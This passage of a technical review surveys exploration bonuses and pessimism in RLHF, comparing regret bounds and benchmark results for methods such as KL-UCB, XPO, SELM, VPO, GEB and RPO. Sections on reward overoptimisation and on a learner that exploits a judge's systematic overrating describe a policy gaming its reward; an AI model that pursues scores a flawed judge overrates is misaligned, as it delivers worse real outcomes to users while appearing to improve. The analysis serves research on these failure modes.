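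**An optimistic bonus.** Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, remove the coverage condition by adding a bonus. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, fits the reward by least squares, adds an upper-confidence-bound margin, and uses the policy that is optimal for the total. The theorem assumes numerical rewards between 0 and 1 with thin-tailed noise, and a finite class that contains the true reward function. With high probability,

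Regret(T) ≤ (d/β) · log(NT/δ), up to a constant

where δ is the allowed chance of failure and d, the eluder dimension, measures how often new data can surprise a learner that has fitted the old data. For linear rewards d itself grows like log T, so the total grows like log² T.

This proof depends on optimism. In the first section's example, β = 0.05 and a response with reward 1 appears once in ten thousand samples. If the learner estimates that reward as 0, its policy keeps producing the response at the same rate. The average squared error on the policy's own responses is then only 0.0001, which would imply a loss of at most 0.002, but the actual loss is 0.54. The learner soon corrects the opposite mistake of overrating a response.

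The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, the learner overestimates every reward. As the reward used to define the policy moves from the true reward toward the estimate, the policy shifts probability toward the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore at least as large under the current policy as under π_f, so the learner can use its own responses to control the loss.

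Zhao and colleagues extend the result to problems with H steps, but the bound grows by a factor of H², which is 250,000 for a response of 500 tokens. This version also assumes Bellman completeness, meaning that computing the values one step earlier from any value function in the class gives another function in the class. They say that both results extend readily to comparisons, but their theorems cover only numerical rewards.

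**Greedy sampling.** Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, drop the bonus as well. In each round the learner draws one response from the policy that is optimal for its maximum-likelihood reward and the other from the reference model. For Bradley-Terry preferences with rewards between 0 and 1, and a finite class that contains the true reward, they prove

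Regret(T) ≤ exp(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ), up to a constant

The exponential comes from the closed-form policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, every optimal policy gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference model's. Since π_f is one of these policies, the learner can bound the error under π_f by exp(1/β) times the error under the reference model, which supplies half the data. In effect, the learner relies on sampling from the reference model for long enough to see every response that could matter.

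They prove a bound of the same form for general preferences, where no reward need exist. They also show that a fixed dataset is enough for the 1/ε rate. In the Bradley-Terry case it must contain at least

(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where C measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from the reference model. The constants here are explicit, so we can read the bound literally. The part that depends on β is about 120 at β = 1 and 79 billion at β = 0.1.

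The simulations compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods on problems with six responses, at β = 1. Regret grew at a similar rate for all the methods and was slightly higher for greedy sampling. With this β and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy produces each response at most 2.7 times as often as the reference model does. A response that the reference model rarely produces is therefore also rare under the optimal policy. Failing to find it usually adds little regret, so the simulations can't show how greedy sampling performs when exploration is difficult.

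### The rarest response worth finding

The lower bound for online DPO and the upper bound for greedy sampling both depend on how rare a response can be before it stops being worth finding. Suppose a response beats all the others by g in reward and the reference model writes it with probability p. Finding it raises the regularised value by at most

β · log(1 − p + p · exp(g/β))

If p is below exp(−g/β), the gain is less than 0.7β. The KL penalty outweighs the benefit of producing such a response often, so a learner loses little by never seeing it. If p is well above exp(−g/β), the gain can approach g. With g = 1, the threshold for p is about one in 3 at β = 1, one in 22,000 at β = 0.1, and one in 485 million at β = 0.05.

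A strong penalty therefore makes deliberate exploration unnecessary because rare responses are not worth finding. When the penalty is weak, they are worth finding, and a passive learner may need as many as exp(g/β) rounds to sample one. The exponential in Wu and colleagues' bound is this waiting time under the least helpful reference model that β allows.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether their exponential factor is necessary. A small change to the example from Xie and colleagues suggests that most of it is necessary. Suppose the good response has reward 1, the ordinary response has reward 0, and the reference model writes the good response with probability p = exp(−0.8/β). Always writing the good response has a regularised value of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while the reference model's value is close to zero. Suppose also that the reward class contains the true reward function and one that rates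 both responses equally. With probability above one third, every pair in the first ½ · exp(0.8/β) rounds consists of two ordinary responses. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, so a greedy learner may choose the one that rates both responses equally and stay at the reference model. Its regret then reaches about 0.1 · exp(0.8/β).

The other factors in the upper bound grow only like a power of 1/β over this many rounds, so they can't account for that much regret. Any number below 1 could replace the 0.8, so no smaller multiple of 1/β in the exponent would be enough. Breaking ties toward the reward function with the higher optimal value would avoid the problem, but that is a form of optimism.

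The next table applies the upper bounds to the original example, in which the good response has probability exp(−1/(8β)). The target is a shortfall of ε = 0.001. The numbers leave out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the range of rewards, so they show only how each bound depends on β and on coverage.

| Method | Bonus? | Bound grows like | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
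| Greedy sampling | No | exp(1/β)/ε | 22 million | 5 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^46 |
| Two-stage sampling | No | D²/β² + 1/(βε) | 10,000 | 21,000 | 670 million |
| KL-UCB (numerical rewards) | Yes | 1/(βε) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| XPO | Yes | C_cov/ε² | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |

With β at 0.05 or above, two-stage sampling has nearly the same guarantee as KL-UCB, so a bonus would add little in this example. D² is only 3.3 at β = 0.05, because the reference model writes the good response 8% of the time. At β = 0.01, D² is about 67,000 and the first stage accounts for nearly all of the 670 million. The coverage term exceeds the rest once β falls below about 0.027. As β falls further, XPO soon has a better guarantee than passive methods despite its slower rate, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how rarely the reference model writes the good response.

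The greedy bound is far too pessimistic at β = 0.05, where the learner should see the good response within about a dozen samples. The bound accounts for β but not for how good the reference model is. With ten features, the bound on the average loss per round falls below 1 after about 27 comparisons at β = 1, 220,000 at β = 0.1 and 4.9 billion at β = 0.05, again leaving out constants and logarithms. For a budget of 100,000 comparisons, the bound is informative only if β is above about 0.11.

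All these values of β assume that rewards range from 0 to 1, but the threshold exp(−g/β) depends on the size of the reward gap g relative to β. With the gap of 6.9 calculated earlier for questions with one correct answer, and with β = 0.1, as in several of the language-model experiments, the threshold is about one in 10^30. A penalty this weak excludes almost nothing that a developer would want to find, so whether passive sampling is good enough depends on the reference model, not on the penalty.

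### Penalties other than KL

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the fast rates to a wider family of penalties, the f-divergences. These have the same form as the alpha-divergences discussed earlier, E_ref[f(u)] with u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), but f can be any convex function with f(1) = 0. The theory requires f′ to be invertible and not defined at zero. This allows the usual KL penalty, forward KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and a mixture of KL and chi-squared, but excludes pure chi-squared and total variation.

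Their optimistic algorithm draws one response from the current policy and the other from the previous policy. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood and gives each response a bonus for how uncertain its comparison with the current policy's responses still is. For linear rewards, this uncertainty is at most the elliptical measure described earlier. The regret bound is

(C_f/β) · d · log(NT/δ), up to a constant

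so the growth with T is the same for every penalty in the family. But C_f can be large. In the paper it is a ratio between the inverse of f′ and that function's derivative, which we can rewrite as the largest value of 1/(u · f″(u)) over the policies that might be optimal. Working this out for each penalty gives:

| Penalty | C_f |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL (the usual one) | 1 |
| KL plus chi-squared | Below 1 |
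| Jensen-Shannon | 1 + the largest ratio u |
| Forward KL | The largest ratio u |

For forward KL and Jensen-Shannon, the bound therefore depends again on coverage by the reference model, even though the algorithm is optimistic. In the first section's example with β = 0.05, the optimal policy under forward KL produces the rare response about 95% of the time, which makes C_f about 9,500. Under the usual penalty, the optimal policy moves just as far from the reference model, but C_f stays at 1. As a response becomes more likely, the curvature of the usual penalty falls as 1/u and that of forward KL falls as 1/u², so errors on a response that the policy has made much more likely matter more under forward KL.

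The optimistic algorithm must solve for the uncertainty in every round, which can be slow. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a second sampling scheme that avoids this step by using how sensitive the optimal policy is to changes in the reward. They interpret the derivative of f as part of the uncertainty, build the sampling policy from it, and prove that the shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/T.

Under the usual KL penalty, if we hold the normalising constant fixed, a small increase in a response's reward raises its probability at a rate of π(y|x)/β. The policy is therefore most sensitive to errors on responses that it already writes often. This rate describes the effect of small errors well, but it can be misleading about how much the learner would gain by correcting a large one. If the policy writes a response once in ten thousand times and the learner estimates its reward as 0, the rate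 is only 0.002 per unit of reward at β = 0.05. But raising the estimate by a full unit would make the policy write that response almost every time.

### Few comparisons, many generated responses

All the bounds above are on the number of comparisons raters make. They leave out the computation needed to generate responses and carry out the optimisation. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi study the base model's computational role in exploration. They argue that poor coverage can make learning computationally demanding even when few comparisons would be enough.

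Rejection sampling gives a simple illustration. Suppose the learner already knows the true reward exactly and needs no more comparisons. It still has to produce responses from the optimal policy. One way is to sample from the reference model and accept each response with probability exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. The accepted responses follow the optimal policy exactly, and each one takes on average

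exp(r_max/β) / Z(x)

samples. In the first section's example with β = 0.05, this is about 10,000 generated responses for each one accepted. If the good response appeared once in 100 million samples instead, the optimal policy would still write it 83% of the time, but each accepted response would take about 83 million samples.

A bonus can make an unseen response worth trying, but the learner still has to produce it. XPO's theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming exact minimisation over the policy class. That is trivial for a class of two policies, but when the class contains every setting of a large network's weights, finding the minimum may be as hard as searching for the response itself.

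A good response can be rare even if none of its tokens is. If it has eight tokens and the model picks each correct token one time in ten, the whole response appears on average once in 100 million samples. A learner that could check each token as it was written would need about ten tries per token, or 80 in all. The optimal value function Q\* would allow such checks, but the learner has to estimate it from feedback on complete responses. Until the learner has produced a good response, that feedback may not show which openings lead to one.

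## How much do the bonuses improve language models?

Most experiments with these bonuses follow the same plan. A language model with seven or eight billion parameters answers about 20,000 prompts. A reward model or preference model picks the better responses in place of people, and the language model trains on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss plus a bonus. The trained model then answers the next batch of prompts. After three rounds, researchers compare its score with that of iterative DPO, the same procedure without the bonus.

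As in the COPO experiments, the bonus can change the data only after the first round. A bonus in the last round's loss cannot help exploration, because nobody collects more data afterwards. If it raises the final score, it must do so in another way, for example by lowering the probability of rejected responses slightly more.

The plan is also an undemanding test of exploration, because plain sampling yields 40,000 responses per round, two for each of 20,000 prompts. If a good kind of response suits many prompts and appears once in 10,000 samples, the first round already contains about four examples of it.

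Using a model as the rater adds another problem, because an optimistic learner tries responses unlike those it has seen, and reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar text. If the rater wrongly gives an odd response a high score, the learner takes that score as evidence that the response is good.

### Small leads that appear after the first round

Zhang and colleagues tested SELM on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tuned the batch size, learning rate and number of iterations for the baseline, iterative DPO, then used the same settings for SELM, which if anything favours the baseline. However, their training pairs could include responses that came with the dataset, so good examples did not have to come from the model's own exploration.

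Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a Llama-3-8B model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. They took their prompts and preference model from a recipe by Dong and colleagues (2024). After three rounds, XPO had a length-corrected score of 29.35% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.33% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, where a language model also judges the answers to a set of difficult user questions, XPO scored 27.2% and iterative DPO scored 24.9%.

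The table shows each method's lead over iterative DPO in percentage points. All the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| SELM, Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2.0 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| XPO, Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2.0 | −1.1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| XPO, Llama 3, Arena-Hard | −0.5 | +3.1 | +2.3 |

Better exploration would produce this pattern. The bonus gives almost no lead, or a small deficit, while all methods train on the starting model's responses, and a lead appears once the bonus has had time to change the data. COPO, by contrast, already led after the first round.

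But Xie and colleagues warn that retraining with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, and no lead in the table is larger than that. The SELM paper reports averages of three runs without a measure of spread. SELM's final lead on Llama also comes partly from a drop in the baseline's score in the last round.

Most of the improvement came from iterative DPO itself. Zephyr started at 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and reached 22.2% without the bonus and 24.3% with it, so the bonus accounted for about an eighth of the total gain. The bonus also accounted for about an eighth of the gain for SELM on Llama, and about a tenth for XPO.

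SELM's answers were about as long as those of iterative DPO, so length does not explain its lead. SELM averaged 1,694 characters on Zephyr, compared with 1,717 for iterative DPO, and 1,948 on Llama, compared with 1,930.

The theory concerns how many comparisons a learner needs, so it also matters whether a bonus saves a round of data collection. XPO did not save a full round, since its scores after two rounds, 24.65% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 23.2% on Arena-Hard, were both below iterative DPO's scores after three. Zhang and colleagues report that SELM on Zephyr beat iterative DPO head to head even when DPO had twice the data. In the usual comparison with GPT-4's answers, however, SELM was still slightly behind DPO after two rounds, which shows no such saving.

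Gains on chat benchmarks generally did not extend to knowledge and reasoning. XPO scored higher than iterative DPO on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and lower on four, averaging 59.6% to DPO's 59.5%. The largest difference was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where XPO solved 76.0% and DPO 72.9%. Both had scored higher after the first round, when XPO solved 76.6% and DPO 77.8%.

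Sampling more responses worked about as well as the bonus. Dong and colleagues drew eight responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst. Their final model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 (31.7%) and lower on Arena-Hard (23.1%). Their method generates four times as many responses and needs more judgments to rank them, but it doesn't change the loss.

### How weak the bonus was

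In the XPO runs, the bias strength α was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second, and zero in the third. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes on each response's log-probability with a weight of β/2, which is 0.05 here, while the bonus pushes with a weight of 0.00001, which is 5,000 times smaller. Because the bonus always pushes downward, its effect can build up over many updates, while the pushes from the DPO loss partly cancel. Even so, such a weak term seems unlikely to change much about which responses the model tries.

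The SELM experiments strengthen this doubt. Zhang and colleagues found that α = 0.0001 gave nearly the same results as iterative DPO, while a large α made the learner too optimistic and less effective. XPO's α was ten times smaller than 0.0001, although the two methods scale their losses differently, so the values are not strictly comparable. Zhang and colleagues also compared values of α on AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark for their main result. If they also used it to choose α, SELM's lead is somewhat inflated.

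Setting α to zero in the third round makes the XPO result easier to interpret, because the last round is then plain DPO. Any remaining lead must come from the first two rounds, which is where exploration would produce one.

The runs also differed from the algorithm in the XPO theorem. Xie and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy, although they warn against this. They also applied the bonus to the responses in the preference data, whereas the algorithm in the theorem applies it to samples from the reference model. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover the procedure they tested.

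### VPO and SE-POPO

Cen and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the online loop that the theory describes. They trained PaLM2-XXS, a small Google model, to write summaries for the TL;DR dataset over 5,000 steps, with a language model giving feedback during training. Every 1,000 steps, a larger model, PaLM2-XS, compared the trained model's summaries with those of the starting model. At the end, they also compared VPO directly with online DPO. They report that VPO performed strongly against the baselines.

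They started α at 0.1 or 0.01 and divided it by the square root of the number of steps plus one, so it was about 70 times smaller by the end. If the DPO loss is an average over each batch, this schedule gives the bonus the same relative weight as α(t) = √t would if the loss were a growing sum, so it meets both of Kumar and Becker's conditions.

Cen and colleagues also ran the three-round test on Zephyr-7B. For VPO, they formed pairs in two ways, by ranking a new response against two from the dataset and by ranking two new responses against each other, and reported the best checkpoint from either procedure. For DPO, they describe only the first procedure. Even if both procedures were equally good, picking the better result would raise VPO's expected score by a little over half the standard deviation between runs.

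In the SE-POPO experiments, changing only the second sampler moved DPO's win rate by almost two points, about as large as the gains that other papers attribute to a bonus. To show that a bonus helps, an experiment therefore has to use the same sampler for the methods with and without it.

In the DEPO experiments, POPO scored 4.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, and XPO scored 2.1 points higher than DPO, close to XPO's 2.0-point lead in its original test. This is some support for a small real effect, although other results in the DEPO paper are hard to reconcile with each other. The COPO paper's AlpacaEval figures for SELM and online DPO match those of Zhang and colleagues in every round, so they do not count as a second test of SELM.

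### A head-to-head test by a competitor

Li and colleagues compared their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) with SELM, XPO and VPO in one setting. They trained Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, using an eight-billion-parameter reward model to rate responses. They then sampled 64 responses to each held-out prompt and measured how often these beat the starting model's.

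The table gives win rates in percent under the usual KL penalty. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment five times for DPO and their own variants, but not for the older bonuses. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Method | Mistral, main result | Mistral, five runs | Llama 3, main result | Llama 3, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 77.49 ± 1.32 | 73.11 | 72.89 ± 0.86 |
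| SELM | 77.56 | | 74.19 | |
| VPO | 78.57 | | 71.61 | |
| XPO | 79.71 | | 72.40 | |
| GEB, −π | 81.00 | 80.60 ± 0.96 | 74.34 | 73.90 ± 1.10 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.00 | 79.69 ± 1.10 | 74.76 | 74.36 ± 0.92 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71 | 79.60 ± 1.01 | 74.98 | 74.55 ± 1.02 |

SELM, VPO and XPO each beat DPO on one model and lost to it on the other. Averaged over the two models, SELM was ahead of DPO by 0.1 points and XPO by 0.3, while VPO was behind by 0.7. The standard deviation is about 1 point per run, so two runs of the same method would often differ by this much. The only sign of a larger effect is XPO's result on Mistral, which is 2.2 points above DPO's five-run mean. DPO's main result on Mistral was itself 0.9 points above that mean.

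The evidence for the new variants is stronger. Over five runs, they led DPO by 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and by 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama. Across both models and all three penalties, 13 of the 18 comparisons with DPO had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one. However, the comparisons are not independent, because those with the same model and penalty share DPO runs.

Tuning may have inflated the main results. Li and colleagues tried bonuses ranging from the same size as the DPO loss to a hundred-millionth of it, and reported the best performance. If five settings were equally good and runs varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the five would still score about 1.2 points above average. The five-run means avoid most of this bias if every repeat used a new seed and an α fixed beforehand. It is unclear whether Li and colleagues ran the same search for SELM,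 XPO and VPO, which they had less reason to tune well than their own method.

Higher win rates in the main test also did not reliably lead to higher scores on AlpacaEval 2.0. On Llama, the arctanh variant had the highest win rate but scored 24.9%, below DPO's 25.7%, while the −π variant scored 28.3%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the three variants solved 68.4% to 71.0% and DPO solved 67.6%. The sampling error of each score is about 2 points.

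#### Is exploration the reason?

The three GEB variants should explore differently. In the two-response example, the −π bonus moved probability toward the rare response from the start, while the 1/π bonus moved it away. But in training, the five-run means of these two variants differed by less than a point on each model, and in opposite directions, which suggests that the difference in exploration had little effect.

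All three variants lower the probability of rejected responses, which the DPO loss already does, so part of their gain may come from a slightly different training loss rather than from better data. Training two models with plain DPO, one on responses collected with the bonus and one on responses collected without it, would test this directly.

The bonuses hardly changed the measured diversity of responses. Li and colleagues calculated the share of word sequences in the last round's responses that were distinct. For two-word sequences, the share was 27.0% with DPO and 26.9% to 27.4% with the bonuses. For four-word sequences, it was 84.2% with DPO and 84.2% to 84.5% with the bonuses. These measures would not detect a new idea expressed in familiar words, but they give little sign that the model was trying many new kinds of response.

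The responses also tended to be less probable under the reference model, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of exploration. But the same would happen if the policy had only moved further from the reference model towards the kinds of responses that raters already favoured. It would also happen if the responses were longer, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole text.

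Another experiment supports their criticism of the uncentred bonus. They trained with J\*(r) after dropping the constant, as in their theoretical analysis. Under the usual KL penalty this bonus is zero, so the results match DPO's. Under the Hellinger and forward KL penalties, it lowered the win rate by roughly 1 to 4 points in three of four cases and raised it by 0.6 points in the fourth. This fits the prediction that the uncentred bonus pulls the policy back toward the reference model. They did not test a centred bonus under these two penalties.

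### Mathematics problems the model often fails

In theory, a bonus helps most when the reference model rarely produces a good response. Li and colleagues tested this with about 17,000 mathematics problems. They removed about 5,000 that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. They used a program that checks answers instead of a reward model, and every training pair contained one correct and one wrong response.

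The results are pass@16 scores, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 | 56.94 |
| GEB, −π | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 | 61.87 |
| GEB, 1/π | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 | 62.75 |
| GEB, arctanh | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 | 62.26 |

These gains, about 5 to 6 points on average, are the largest in any of the language-model tests above. They are also more trustworthy than a reward model's scores, because an odd but wrong solution cannot earn a high reward from an answer checker. The strongest evidence comes from OlympiadBench, where the percentages are based on 675 problems, so a gain of 7 or 8 points is more than sampling error between problems would normally produce. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the gain there is equivalent to solving fewer than two more.

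Pass@16 is a suitable measure of exploration because a learner that finds a correct solution once in 16 attempts can learn from it in the next round. It is a weaker measure of the quality of a single answer. A model that solves every problem on 10% of its attempts has a pass@16 of 81%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@16 of only 50%, even though a user who asks once is more likely to get a correct answer from it.

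The filter also leaves many problems that are only moderately hard. If the starting model solves a problem on one attempt in five, there is a 64% chance that it fails twice in a row and the problem stays in the training set. A problem for which the model never produces a correct solution yields no training pair. The experiment therefore covers uncommon solutions that ordinary sampling can still find, but not the once-in-ten-thousand responses for which passive exploration should be weakest.

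In percentage points, the gain is larger on OlympiadBench and AIME than on MATH-500, where DPO already solves 90% of the problems and has little room to improve. But as a share of the problems that DPO failed, the gain shrinks as the problems get harder, from about 30% on MATH-500 to 16–19% on OlympiadBench and 7–8% on AIME.

The published scores for this test are not based on repeated runs, unlike those for the chat test. The experiment also lacks a matching run on the 5,000 easier problems, which could have shown whether the bonus's advantage depends on correct solutions being rare.

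## When should the learned reward be biased downward instead?

Optimism works online because the learner collects comparisons on the responses it overrates, and those comparisons correct the error. A learner with a fixed dataset gets no more comparisons, so its overestimates and underestimates both persist. The overestimates can do more harm, because the policy may produce an overrated untested response all the time, whereas avoiding an underrated one only misses a possible improvement.

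Optimisation also tends to select responses whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose a well-tested response has a reward of 0, and 1,000 untested responses each have a true reward of −1. The learner's errors on the untested responses are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of those 1,000 estimates is typically about 0.6, so a learner that maximises estimated reward chooses that response over the tested one, even though its true reward is lower by 1. The estimated reward rises while the true reward falls, which researchers call reward overoptimisation.

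The usual remedy is pessimism, which means preferring policies that do well even under unfavourable reward functions compatible with the data.

### Reversing the sign in VPO

Cen and colleagues make VPO pessimistic by changing one sign. The offline learner chooses the centred reward function that minimises ℓ(r, D) + α · J\*(r), so among functions that fit about equally well it prefers one with a low optimal value. The rest of the derivation stays the same, and the loss becomes

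L_DPO(π) − αβ · E_cal[log π(y|x)]

The extra term equals αβ · KL(π_cal ‖ π) plus a constant. It pulls the policy toward π_cal, whereas the online version pushes it away. With no data, the loss is lowest when the policy equals π_cal.

In the earlier two-response example, β is 1, the reference model produces the rare response 10% of the time, and π_cal is the reference model. If the rare response wins its only comparison, the unbiased fit gives it an unlimited reward lead, and the policy always produces it. With the pessimistic bias and α = 1, the lead settles at about 1.4 and the policy produces the rare response 30% of the time. With α = 5, the policy produces it 17% of the time.

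The pessimistic criterion is also easier to minimise. Both ℓ and J\* are convex functions of the rewards, so their sum is convex too, and gradient descent on the rewards can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The online criterion can have such minima because subtracting J\* can make it non-convex. If a neural network computes the rewards, even the pessimistic criterion can have them, because the rewards are not a linear function of the network's weights.

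### An adversary who picks the reward

Convexity also gives the method a second interpretation. J\*(r) is itself a maximum over policies, so the learner is solving a minimum over rewards of a maximum over policies. Cen and colleagues show that the order can be exchanged, which means that the learned policy maximises

min over r of { J(r, π) + ℓ(r, D)/α }

The inner minimum acts like an adversary that sees the policy and then picks the reward function that makes that policy look worst, subject to a penalty of 1/α for each unit of poor fit to the data. Contradicting a hundred consistent verdicts adds a large penalty, but giving a low reward to an untested response adds almost none. The policy's value therefore has to come from responses that the data support. A larger α shrinks the penalty and makes the learner more cautious.

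Centring makes every candidate reward function average zero under π_cal, so the adversary cannot lower that policy's expected reward.

As in the online version, the penalty for poor fit replaces the usual confidence set. Here the penalty acts like a confidence set whose size depends on the policy, so it does not correspond to any fixed confidence level.

For rewards that are linear in d known features, Cen and colleagues set α = √N for N comparisons and prove that the shortfall in regularised value shrinks like 1/√N when the data have good coverage. Unlike their online bound, this one has no factor exponential in 1/β, but it grows exponentially with C, the limit on the length of the weight vector. The paper gives this factor as exp(C) in the theorem, but the correct factor appears to be exp(2C), as in the online bound.

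Pessimism normally needs data that cover only one good policy, but this bound also depends on κ_D, which measures how poorly the data determine the difference between the *learned* policy and π_cal. If the comparisons never vary in some feature direction, the proof shows only that κ_D² is at most 4N, so the bound on the shortfall can grow like √N. The pull toward π_cal should keep κ_D small in practice, but the theorem does not prove this.

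### Supervised fine-tuning as pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from the adversary and arrive at the same kind of loss. Their adversary tries to shrink the policy's lead over a baseline policy, π_base, which plays the part of π_cal. Their method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), minimises the average DPO loss plus

−αβ · E_base[log π(y|x)]

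Here π_base is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset, so the extra term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on them. Developers had already been adding that loss to DPO without this justification.

In a small example, the reference model writes three responses, a, b and c, 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of π(b) to π(a), so it is lowest when b has zero probability, however a and c share the rest. A policy that writes a half the time and c half the time therefore fits the data perfectly. The supervised term prevents this by raising the probability of a to 100%.

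The choice of baseline matters here too. If π_base were the reference model, c would stay at exactly 10%, because only the extra term in the loss would depend on c's probability. With the preferred responses as π_base, c's probability falls to zero, even if its true reward is 2. The learner can't tell whether c's true reward is high or low from a fixed dataset that contains no judgment of c.

Liu and colleagues' theorem reflects this limit. It bounds how far the learned policy's expected reward, without the KL penalty, can fall below that of any chosen competitor π. With rewards between 0 and R, and leaving out constants, the gap is at most about

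[(1 + exp(R))² · (C_π² + 1) · √log(M/δ) + E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)]] / √N

where M measures the size of the reward class, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and C_π measures how badly the data could mislead the learner about π's lead over π_base. If the competitor is π_base itself, C_π is zero, so the learned policy does nearly as well as the preferred responses once N is large. If c were the best response and the competitor always wrote c, C_π would be infinite and the theorem would promise nothing.

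Unlike the VPO bound, this bound does not require the data to cover the learned policy. It still grows quickly with the range of rewards, R. Raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 2.6 million. Extending the guarantee to the practical loss also requires a reward class that behaves like a convex set, and a class of neural networks may not behave this way.

In the experiments, α was 0.005. Liu and colleagues trained one model based on Mistral-7B and one based on Gemma-7B. GPT-4 was the judge in all three tests.

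| | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head to head on 150 held-out prompts | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

RPO leads in every comparison, but with 150 prompts a head-to-head win rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither 56% nor 54% is clearly above 50%. Training details mattered more than RPO's extra loss term. An earlier DPO model with the same starting point and dataset as the Mistral runs scored 13.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 8 points below Liu and colleagues' DPO run.

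They also tracked the probability of the preferred responses during training. It fell steadily under DPO and stayed notably higher under RPO. This fits their account of overoptimisation, but RPO's loss directly raises the probability of those responses, so it would be expected to have this effect whatever caused the fall under DPO.

### The ARC-Challenge tests

Cen and colleagues tested pessimistic VPO on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,119 training questions, they paired the correct answer with three wrong ones, which gave 3,357 comparisons. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL for 3,000 steps, and measured accuracy on 1,172 test questions every 500 steps. The baselines were DPO and IPO, a DPO variant that does not convert preferences into Bradley-Terry rewards.

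VPO was more accurate than IPO. DPO's accuracy declined as training went on, while VPO's did not. The conference version of the paper claims only this, whereas the preprint's February 2025 revision claims that VPO performed significantly better than both baselines.

The decline under DPO shows a policy getting worse as it fits a fixed dataset more closely, and measuring it on a test with known answers makes it more convincing than a judge's score would. The evidence that pessimism about untested answers explains VPO's advantage is weaker. Cen and colleagues used the correct answers as π_cal, so the extra term is a supervised loss on them. The training pairs also cover the wrong options, which leaves few plausible answers untested. Supervised training on the correct answers alone would have been a useful baseline.

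The online and offline gains are also weak evidence for either optimism or pessimism. The DPO loss already lowers the probability of rejected responses and raises the probability of correct ones. VPO's extra term strengthens the first effect online and the second offline, so in practice the optimistic and pessimistic terms each add to something DPO already does, despite their opposite signs in the theory. On the Mistral starting model that RPO used, also with UltraFeedback data, SELM's optimistic term raised the AlpacaEval score by 2.1 points over iterative DPO, the same as RPO's gain over offline DPO.

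### When more comparisons don't help

The case for optimism in online learning assumes that new comparisons correct the learner's mistakes. Random errors by the rater don't undermine it. A person who picks the wrong response in 10% of comparisons, at random, still favours the better one on average, and further comparisons show which one that is. But if the rater is a reward model that overrates a certain kind of odd response, it will overrate it every time, and further comparisons will only make the learner more certain of what the rater prefers.

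A response that the reference model produces once in ten thousand samples might have a true reward of −1 but a score of 1 from the judge. An optimistic learner tries it early. The response wins 73% of its comparisons with ordinary responses, and with β = 0.05 the policy ends up writing it almost every time, so the true average reward falls from 0 to −1. Regret is still low under the judge's reward, and the theorems hold for that reward. A passive learner would probably have needed thousands of comparisons to find the response, so its poor exploration would have protected it for a while.

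Whether the bonus does more good than harm depends on how often the judge is wrong about unusual responses. If one in 10,000 unusual responses is excellent and the judge wrongly gives a top score to one in 1,000, then about ten of every eleven top scores it gives them are mistakes.

The KL penalty gives some protection against the judge's errors because it discourages responses that are very rare under the reference policy, whether or not their higher reward is deserved. But a penalty strong enough to prevent the policy from exploiting those errors also prevents it from learning equally rare good responses.

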